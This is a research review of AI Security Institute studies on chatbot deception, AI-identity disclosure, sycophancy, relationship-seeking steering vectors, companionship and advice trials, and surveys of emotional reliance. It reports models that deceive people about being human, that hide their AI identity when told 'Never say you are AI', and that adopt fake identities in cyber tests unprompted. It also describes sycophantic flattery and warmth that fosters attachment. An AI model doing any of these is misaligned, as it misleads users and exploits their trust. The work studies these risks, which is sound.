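In her talk published in December 2025, Gausen said her team had studied 16,000 people interacting with AI in deceptive social deduction games. She called the AI "superhuman in the ability to extract secret information". The players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. She did not say what the secret was, but it was presumably the player's gender.

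This account is based on the talk. AISI had listed no post about the game by late October 2026, and Gausen did not give success rates, name the models or say how much the incentive was worth. With so many players, even a small advantage could be statistically significant. If 4,000 games had a human detective and another 4,000 had an AI detective, a gap of about 2 percentage points would be larger than chance usually produces. "Superhuman" could describe a gap of 2 points or 30. The human detectives were probably ordinary participants, not trained interviewers.

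The incentive made the test harder for the AI than everyday use, since users often volunteer personal details to chatbots. But the incentive applied only if the partner was an AI, so players who took the chatbot for a person had less reason to be careful, and the chatbot could have done well largely by passing as human.

Gausen presented the result as evidence about deception, but a detective can ask shrewd questions without deceiving anyone. She did not report how well the AI lied when it was the target. The chatbot may have deceived players about being human. That would be a narrower finding than the claim in the talk's written summary that AI systems "beat humans at deception".

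Other researchers have tested AI deception more directly, but on a smaller scale. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game that ran in Italy for three days, players questioned AI agents and tried to identify the deceptive one. They succeeded in 56.6% of 415 sessions, only slightly better than chance. The deceptive agent gave shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, but players did not use these clues. In a test of impersonation, *Who are you?* (2026), an AI and a human friend each pretended to be a particular person, and interrogators chose the AI as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, this could easily be luck.

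*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found that chatbots instructed to extract participants' real personal details did so effectively, and that a prompt was enough to set them up. Some participants gave false or incomplete details, so the amount a chatbot collects can overstate what an attacker would learn.

In all these experiments, researchers gave the AI its task. In one of the institute's 2026 cyber tests, models adopted fake identities and deceived real people on their own initiative, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026).

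### Whether a chatbot admits to being AI

*RealityTest*, a human-influence publication the institute released on 8 June 2026, examines what happens when people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Gausen and Sarenne Wallbridge led the research. According to AISI's accompanying summary, people who don't know what they are talking to may share sensitive information too freely and be easier to deceive or manipulate.

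The team first asked 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or an AI. About 63% had, mostly in customer service. Few of the reported cases were scams, so the team also read 50 Reddit discussions about cases such as financial fraud and fake dating profiles.

The researchers then showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of an invented conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The participants wrote or recorded 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Only 31% of the replies asked directly, as in "Are you a bot?". Another 18% asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% asked for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. About 3% tried a trick, such as demanding a recipe to see whether the other party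 would obey. The remaining 37% did not explicitly test for AI, partly because some people misunderstood the task. People were less direct in the dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real person.

For the main test, the researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about revealing that it was an AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human.

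Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate in text. GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time and the older GPT-4o only 13%. Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. Question wording explained more of the variation than the choice of model (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech), so a developer that tested its model with a few standard questions could get a misleading score.

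The researchers tested the best performers further by changing their instructions. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%. Conversation length had no consistent effect, and the same model might disclose more often after 20 turns on one subject but less often on another.

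Evasions lower a model's score just as false claims to be human do, so a low score does not mean that the model usually lies. Under the institute's definition, only deliberate misinformation is deception. When a company forbids its chatbot to admit to being AI, the company has also decided to mislead. The results show that anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions, including a scammer, can usually stop it from saying clearly that it is AI.

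### What sycophancy is

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy in *Ask Don't Tell* as a model's tendency to favour affirming the user over engaging critically. A sycophantic chatbot may agree too readily, flatter users or let their mistakes pass.

If a man tells a chatbot he is convinced that stopping his prescribed medication is a personal choice, not a medical one, a sycophantic chatbot might praise his independence and leave out the risks. A deceptive chatbot deployed by a company that sells herbal remedies might falsely tell him that the manufacturer has recalled his pills. Unlike deception, which misinforms the user to achieve something, sycophancy needs no plan and may involve no false statements. It also differs from persuasion, because the model moves towards the user's opinion instead of trying to change it.

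Researchers call sycophancy "progressive" when the user happens to be right and "regressive" when the model endorses a mistake. Dubois and colleagues cite research that links sycophancy to training methods that reward models for satisfying users. Sycophancy becomes hard to distinguish from deception if a model has detected that a user is wrong but agrees with them anyway to please them.

### How phrasing changes the answer

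*Ask Don't Tell* tested whether the way users phrase their messages makes models more sycophantic. The researchers, all from the institute, used GPT-5 to generate 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people could disagree, covering hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They then had each question rewritten in ten other ways, as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction, with versions for and against. The beliefs and convictions were written in both the first person ("I believe") and the third ("the user believes"). Including both sides matters because a model that consistently favoured one side would agree with one version and disagree with the other.

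This gave 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also graded every answer, giving 0 to 3 points for each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15.

The table shows the estimated effect of each phrasing on sycophancy, measured on the statistical model's scale. Zero is the average across phrasings, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

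| Phrasing | Example | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Beethoven the greatest composer? | −2.93 |
| Statement | Beethoven is the greatest composer. | −0.14 |
| Belief | I believe that Beethoven is the greatest composer. | 0.72 |
| Conviction | I am convinced that Beethoven is the greatest composer. | 0.82 |

Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues found that all other phrasings scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale, which would be 3.6 points out of 15. But the median score was only 1, even though most prompts were not questions, so some very sycophantic answers probably raised the average, and the gap for a typical answer was probably smaller. First-person phrasing also produced more sycophancy than third-person phrasing (0.88 against 0.66).

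Part of the gap follows from the definition of sycophancy, because a question like the one about Beethoven gives the model no opinion to agree with, so its reply can hardly score for excessive agreement. Statements, beliefs and convictions all take a side, so the differences among them are more informative. Most of the increase from statements to convictions came from adding "I believe" or "the user believes" to a plain statement, and going from belief to conviction added little. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) used a different measure on six models and also found that sycophancy rose with the user's expressed certainty.

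GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models (0.90), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (−0.24) and GPT-5 (−0.66). As a grader, Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher scores than GPT-5, and this gap was almost as large as the gap between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's own sycophancy scores. The researchers adjusted for the grader when comparing phrasings, but did not check the scores against human judgements. The study is therefore better evidence of which phrasing produces more sycophancy than of how much sycophancy there is.

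### Which remedy worked

The researchers tried to reduce sycophancy by having a model turn the user's message into a question before answering it. In the one-step version, the same model rewrote the message and replied. In the two-step version, one model rewrote it and passed only the question to another. For comparison, they told a model to answer "without being sycophantic", or to repeat the message before responding.

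| Instruction | Estimated sycophancy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the message and respond | 1.13 | Comparison |
| Respond without being sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Turn the message into a question, then respond (one step) | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Pass only the question to another model (two steps) | −0.55 | 1.68 |

The two-step version worked best, probably because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić likewise found that such an instruction helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. They nearly eliminated sycophancy by having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

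AISI's summary of 28 April 2026, *Ask Don't Tell*, recommends that developers add the rewriting step to a chatbot's standing instructions and that users ask questions instead of stating beliefs. Both changes are easy to make, but turning a statement into a question can remove important context. If the message from the man with the prescription is turned into a general question about personal autonomy, the reply may be more balanced, but the question may no longer mention that he is about to stop his medication. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could change a user's meaning, particularly on medical and mental health questions, and that people may sometimes want reassurance. They did not test whether rewriting made answers more accurate, and their questions had no agreed answers to check against.

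The prompts were also synthetic, and each conversation lasted one turn. Figures from real conversations suggest that sycophancy varies considerably by subject. The AI blogger Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Models in the institute's experiment were also more sycophantic about relationships than about medical or mental health topics.

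None of these figures measures how sycophancy affects users. The institute's political information trial tested a flattering chatbot only for its effect on factual knowledge, so it does not show how flattery affects people seeking advice they may act on, such as whether to leave a partner.

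## Randomised trials of AI companionship and personal advice

In 2025 the institute ran two trials in which people talked to a chatbot about their own lives. Hannah Rose Kirk, a researcher at the institute and at Oxford, led the larger one, which tested whether a month of talking to a friendlier model made people more attached to it. The other tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their health, careers and relationships. Both teams also measured well-being, and neither found a lasting benefit.

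### How a steering vector works

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to make different versions of one open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The versions were meant to differ in how much they sought a relationship with the user, and as little as possible in other ways.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to traits in the model's writing, such as warmth. A steering vector is one of these directions. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's replies towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes them away:

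steered activation = original activation + (λ × vector)

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose, and the trial used five values, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) to +1 (the warmest). At 0 the model behaved as usual. If a user mentioned a quarrel with her sister, the model at −1 might list some ways to reopen the conversation. At +1 it might say that it had felt the same ache and had been hoping she would come back.

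To find the direction, the researchers had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Training then adjusted the vector to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible across nearly 16,000 pairs:

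loss = −log σ( d × β × [ log(p′(warm) ÷ p(warm)) − log(p′(cold) ÷ p(cold)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and p′ is the probability after the vector is added (d = 1) or subtracted (d = −1). The training procedure chooses d at random. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The loss falls when adding the vector makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely, and when subtracting it does the reverse.

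Steering was more complicated than writing "be warm and friendly" in the model's instructions, but harder for a participant to undo by asking the model to stop. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that had only been given instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

### Why the trial allows causal claims

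Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different doses of relationship-seeking and used the same model and screen for everyone, so the dose groups differed only in the strength of the vector. Comparing users of commercial products cannot show how relationship-seeking affects people, because people who install Replika, a companion app, may already differ from ChatGPT users, and the two products also differ in memory, appearance, price and much else.

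However, the vector changed more than friendliness. As the dose rose from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants with a warmer model therefore also had a more agreeable one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. On most other tests, including those of knowledge and reasoning, the model's scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal at the doses used.

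### What the participants did

The main group was 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed their emotional and personal lives or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

A second group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them, so comparisons between a month of use and a single conversation are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses. Neither group went without AI.

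After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Every Friday they answered questions about their attachment to the model. At the start and end of the month, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep playing a slot machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

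The table compares people whose models had a positive dose with people whose models had a negative one, on scales from 0 to 100. Except for helpfulness, all the differences are larger than chance would plausibly produce.

| Participants' rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.44 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.22 |
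| Felt connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Saw the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

People's preference for relationship-seeking models weakened over time. In the first conversation, they rated these models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings for relationship-seeking models, and the rest from rising ratings for relationship-avoiding ones. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster among people with more relationship-seeking models.

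Gausen's summary, that liking goes down while wanting goes up, is correct, but the changes were small. Ratings of the warm models fell only about 3 points over the month, and people still found them more engaging than the cold models at the end. Separation distress also rose among people who used cold models, and raising the dose by one full unit added only 0.61 points a week, a barely statistically significant estimate. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people may have become sadder without becoming more attached.

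The researchers also measured attachment through participants' behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish straight away. The fee was fixed, so participants were not paid extra for the time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. But people with the coldest model also said goodbye fairly often, and on average goodbye rates did not differ clearly between the warm and cold models.

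To see whether individuals' liking and wanting of the AI moved in different directions, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people, while 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern, which implies shares of roughly 25% and 21%. The figure is one in 11, or about 27% against 18%, when people who discussed emotional subjects with a relationship-seeking model are compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

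A person counts towards the 23% even if their liking fell by only a point while their sadness rose by only a point, and about a fifth of people with cold models showed the pattern too, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Gausen said that relationships with AI "lead to" self-reinforcing loops of attachment and distress. Kirk and colleagues write more cautiously that such loops may form. Their evidence is a positive correlation between sadness about the conversations ending and later interest in AI companionship.

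### The strongest effect came at a moderate dose

Of the five doses of warmth, +0.5 produced the highest engagement ratings, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future AI companionship. At +1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it than at +0.5. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that the model's claims of lived experience and gushing emotion put users off. They tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below +0.5.

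Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score relationship-seeking in replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the dose with the strongest effect than to a neutral one.

Giving the model a memory made little difference to attachment, although participants easily noticed it. One reason may be that warm models seemed to remember people even when they had no memory. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

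### Well-being after a month

People's mood was 2.5 points out of 100 higher after conversations with relationship-seeking models than after conversations with relationship-avoiding ones, but this effect also faded over the month. By the end, the dose made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction.

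People who talked about their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than people who had a single conversation, while the policy debaters were somewhat better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who talked about their emotions might have gained more from spending the time differently. This interpretation relies on the comparison with the single-conversation group, which was not randomised.

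The trial found no benefit to participants' well-being, but the attachment did not make the average participant ill, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Attachment that does not improve well-being may still be worth avoiding. The trial provides little evidence about people already in crisis, because it studied the general population and monitored participants' welfare closely.

### Why training could select for relationship-seeking

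In a common form of post-training, people compare two replies and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like it. Suppose two replies are equally useful, but one opens with a warm remark. If slightly more people pick the warm one, training makes the model slightly warmer. Over thousands of comparisons the effect builds up, even if nobody wants users to become attached.

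People usually make these choices after a single exchange, when relationship-seeking models appeal most. A developer who measured only first conversations in Kirk's trial would have found an 11-point advantage for the warm models, nearly three times their advantage a month later. Users' dislike of excessive warmth would not protect them much, because the level of warmth they found most engaging also made them most attached.

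Collecting ratings later would weaken this pressure but not remove it, since people still preferred the warm models in the twentieth conversation. Asking only how helpful the models are might weaken it more. Participants rated warm and cold models as almost equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who trained only on those ratings would have had little reason to add warmth.

Another experiment found a similar preference for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more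 likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Training on preferences may have made commercial models friendlier. The rise across the 100 models is consistent with this, but none of this evidence proves it, because some developers may have decided that a friendly product would sell.

### The trial of personal advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, the chatbot advised them on a problem in their chosen area. These eight conditions differed in how much the chatbot's instructions stressed safety and specific actions, and in whether it knew personal details about the participant.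 The ninth was a control group, who talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Discussing a problem therefore raised the rate by 16 percentage points, not by the widely quoted 75%. The chatbot also gave much more advice in conversations about problems, so people in that group had more advice to follow.

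A language model sorted the conversations by topic. People followed advice most often on health (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). These figures cover a different set of participants, so they do not average to 75.6%. People followed advice more often when the chatbot had personal details (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%).

The researchers were most concerned that people did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes based on its consequences, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% did so. However, the researchers could not assign people serious problems at random, and good advice on a serious matter may be worth following. In an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted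 moral advice from an AI when it was badly justified, which suggests that they are not simply credulous.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby (−0.09 on the researchers' combined scale, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At least part of this gap arose because talking about hobbies had briefly improved people's mood. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are already ready to change something in their lives.

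Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people who crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, because a few people could get much worse without changing the average much. About 6% to 8% did, with no clear difference between conditions. But the control group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points.

The advice may also have been safer than an ordinary chatbot's, because a second model checked every reply and the system replaced any that it flagged as potentially harmful. A later review found that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have received at least one of them without the filter. Deciding what counted as harmful was difficult, and the professionals whose ratings were used to train the filter showed only slight to fair agreement.

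Most importantly, the researchers relied on participants' own reports that they had followed the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice changed a decision that cost people money. Participants decided how much to donate after consulting an AI, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This shows that people's high opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to whether they will act on its advice. It does not show that advice never changes behaviour, because AI has raised donations in other experiments where that was its goal.

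*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction or sensibly reconsidered, and a measure of commitment cannot show which.

### What outside trials found

Independent researchers have mostly found small effects on loneliness or none. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games, an AI-free comparison that Kirk's trial lacked. They found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks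 after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which counts against calling companion chatbots inherently addictive.

However, the trial had fewer than 80 people left in each group, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Kirk's trial could detect effects several times smaller. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more effect on their relationships, mostly for the better. This is a correlation based on what people believed about themselves, and seeing Replika as more humanlike was not linked to their scores on a separate scale of social health.

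In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers gave American students either an AI well-being app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive moods, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness, though the effects on belonging and loneliness were very small (about 0.04 and 0.03 in standardised terms). People on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Because Flourish was designed to improve well-being, the result does not contradict the findings on general-purpose chatbots.

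The closest parallel to Kirk's trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or voice, on personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

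In Kirk's trial, by contrast, emotional conversations increased what the researchers called reliance by 8.6 points out of 100. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials used different questions and different comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. A debate about rail fares gives people little reason to do either. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt distressed when separated from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it.

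Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month. They chose how long to talk to it, so this does not show that heavy use causes harm.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found a clearer effect of the assigned topic. Among people assigned personal topics, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while willingness to discuss them with a human fell by about 10 percentage points. Among those assigned non-personal topics, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI hardly changed. This fits Kirk's finding that a month of emotional conversations made people more interested in AI companionship.

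The most worrying result for human relationships is that people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. It comes from the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which included 1,364 Americans, some of whom used no study chatbot. One of the eight authors works at the institute, so the trial is not wholly independent of it. People with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The researchers suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot makes friends and family seem like harder work.

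### Volunteers, dropout and time

Almost everyone in these trials used a chatbot because a researcher had assigned it, whereas people who download a companion choose to, and that choice seems to matter. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI, although the AI's replies to them were no more empathetic. Trials that assign chatbots may therefore understate how much willing users enjoy a companion. But five minutes with an AI also made people who had wanted a human more likely to choose an AI next time, so attachment can develop without an initial preference for one.

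Few people dropped out of the institute's trials. About 91% of those who began Kirk's month of conversations finished it, and about 95% returned in the advice trial, with no clear differences between conditions. The trial with OpenAI enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. Its results therefore apply to people willing to talk to ChatGPT nearly every day for a month. The trial would overstate the public's enthusiasm for AI if people left because they found the chatbot dull, and would understate harm if they left because it upset them.

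A month is also a short time to judge a relationship. Participants in Kirk's trial spent between 100 and 200 minutes in their assigned conversations, which some companion users could match in a day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study could not assign anyone to a year of companionship, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. It corrected for this statistically, but people whose lives were going badly may still have both turned to the chatbot and withdrawn from their friends. The randomised trials avoid that problem, but none ran for longer than six weeks.

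## Tracking emotional reliance and AI dependence across society

The institute's Societal Resilience team uses surveys, online forums and public software listings to study how many people in Britain already turn to AI for comfort, what happens when their app stops working, and which firms have begun to let AI move money. A randomised trial can show how a month of chatbot use affects volunteers, but it can't answer these questions. The team's sources cover far more people and organisations than an experiment does, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect.

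### How the team works and what it chose to study

The Societal Resilience team starts with the places where people use AI and does not control what happens there, whereas a testing team sets a model tasks and scores the results. A model could pass every test and still contribute to a serious failure if most of a region's food distributors used it to plan deliveries and their staff forgot how to plan them without it.

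In summer 2025, AISI argued in *Navigating the uncharted* that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them, rather than from the technology itself. The team's job is to monitor that adoption and give the government risk assessments. It maps where people use AI, studies who is most at risk, builds systems to follow changes over time and tests possible remedies. It also runs some experiments of its own.

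The team started with four priorities:

- Critical overreliance: people depending so heavily on AI to run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence: human-like systems leaving users open to manipulation and unhealthy attachment, especially young and vulnerable people.
- Fraud and crime: criminals using AI for more convincing scams, on a larger scale and at greater speed.
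- Financial system instability: AI agents making interconnected decisions that lead to market crashes or shortages of cash.

AISI said it chose risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. The last condition makes sense for a small team, but it favours harms that leave public evidence. Unhappy users of companion apps complain on Reddit and developers publish payment tools on GitHub, but an electricity company has little reason to disclose how much its control-room staff rely on AI.

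In its published work, AISI has given the most attention to emotional dependence and finance. In 2026 it announced a method for measuring how much text models can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The method tests models rather than observing criminals. By late October 2026, AISI had listed no post devoted to overreliance in energy, supply chains or telecommunications.

### How many people use AI for emotional purposes

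AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a survey of 2,028 UK adults. In it, 33% said they had turned to AI for emotional support, company or social contact in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. If weekly and daily were separate answers, about 12% did so at least once a week.

These categories are broad enough that a student who once asked ChatGPT how to apologise to a flatmate could say yes, and so could someone who talks to an AI girlfriend every night. The survey counted general chatbots and voice assistants as well as companion apps. Among people who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, according to Kirk and colleagues. That 5% is about 33 people, less than 2% of everyone surveyed.

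The survey therefore measured use, not reliance, which would require asking how people cope without the AI or what they have given up for it. Even the 4% who use it daily may include people who would hardly notice if it disappeared. AISI nevertheless described its findings as "early signs of emotional impact on users", and its executive summary reported the 33% figure as "over a third".

The 2,028 people were the main group in Kirk's month-long trial. They answered before talking to their assigned chatbot, so the trial could not have affected their answers. But they had all agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and people who avoid AI would be less likely to agree to that. Matching the sample to the census by age, gender and race does not correct for this. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional use was much more common among heavy users of AI, so a sample with too many of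 them would overstate the national figure. The margin of error from chance alone is about 2 percentage points for a sample of this size, and the bias from recruitment could be larger.

### The Oxford survey

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reported a similar figure. The survey of 2,002 UK adults, partly funded by the institute, was conducted in December 2025 and published the following July. It found that 31% of regular users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions.

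The two percentages are close, but they have different denominators.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Enock and Margetts |
|---|---|---|
| Use that counted | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Personal and emotional support |
| How often | At least once in the past year | "Occasionally" or "very often" |
| Percentage reported | 33% of all participants | 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly |
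| Share of the whole sample | 33% | About 21% |

The last figure follows from the Oxford results. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, and 73% of those used one at least weekly, so 68% of the sample were regular users. Taking 31% of that group gives 21% of the sample, which excludes anyone who uses chatbots less often.

Enock and Margetts also asked about "deep and meaningful conversations" (25% of regular users) and role-play (14%), which the institute might have counted as companionship or social interaction. Depending on how far the three groups overlap, between 21% and 48% of the Oxford sample regularly used chatbots and did at least one of these things. The institute's 33% falls within that range, so the surveys don't contradict each other.

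Both figures could still be too high. The Oxford team recruited through Prolific, whose members spend more time online than most people, and 59% of the sample had a degree. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their figures for overall use are probably unrepresentative. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which only 35% of people used such tools weekly, about half the Oxford share. If 31% of those weekly users sought emotional support, that would be about 11% of adults.

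The surveys differ far more on companion apps. In the Oxford sample, 20% had tried one at some point, against fewer than 2% in the institute's. Some of the gap comes from the Oxford survey counting any past use, since nearly a third of those users had tried companions only once or twice. The purpose of use may explain another part, because someone who acts out a pirate adventure on Character.AI has used a companion app but may not think of it as emotional support. Neither reason seems enough to explain a tenfold difference, so any estimate of the number of companion users in Britain is very uncertain.

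The age pattern is more consistent. In the Oxford survey, the odds of using AI for emotional support fell by 26% with each additional decade of age, and Kirk's figures imply a fall of about 18%. In the Oxford survey, men's odds were about a third lower than women's, and education made no clear difference. Only 38% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, and respondents as a whole trusted friends and family, experts and online search more.

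The Oxford Internet Institute described a growing trend when it announced the results in *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), but a single survey can't establish one. To measure growth, researchers would have to ask comparable samples the same question in different years.

### When Character.AI stopped working

The institute's other evidence on emotional reliance comes from a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, which had about 2.5 million members. For the Trends Report, AISI followed the forum over several days and looked at what happened when Character.AI failed.

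Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour in total. During an outage on 10 June 2025, the rate rose to more than 30 times that average, and negative posts increased sharply. Many members described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which AISI called symptoms of withdrawal. Others described losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, or asked other users for support.

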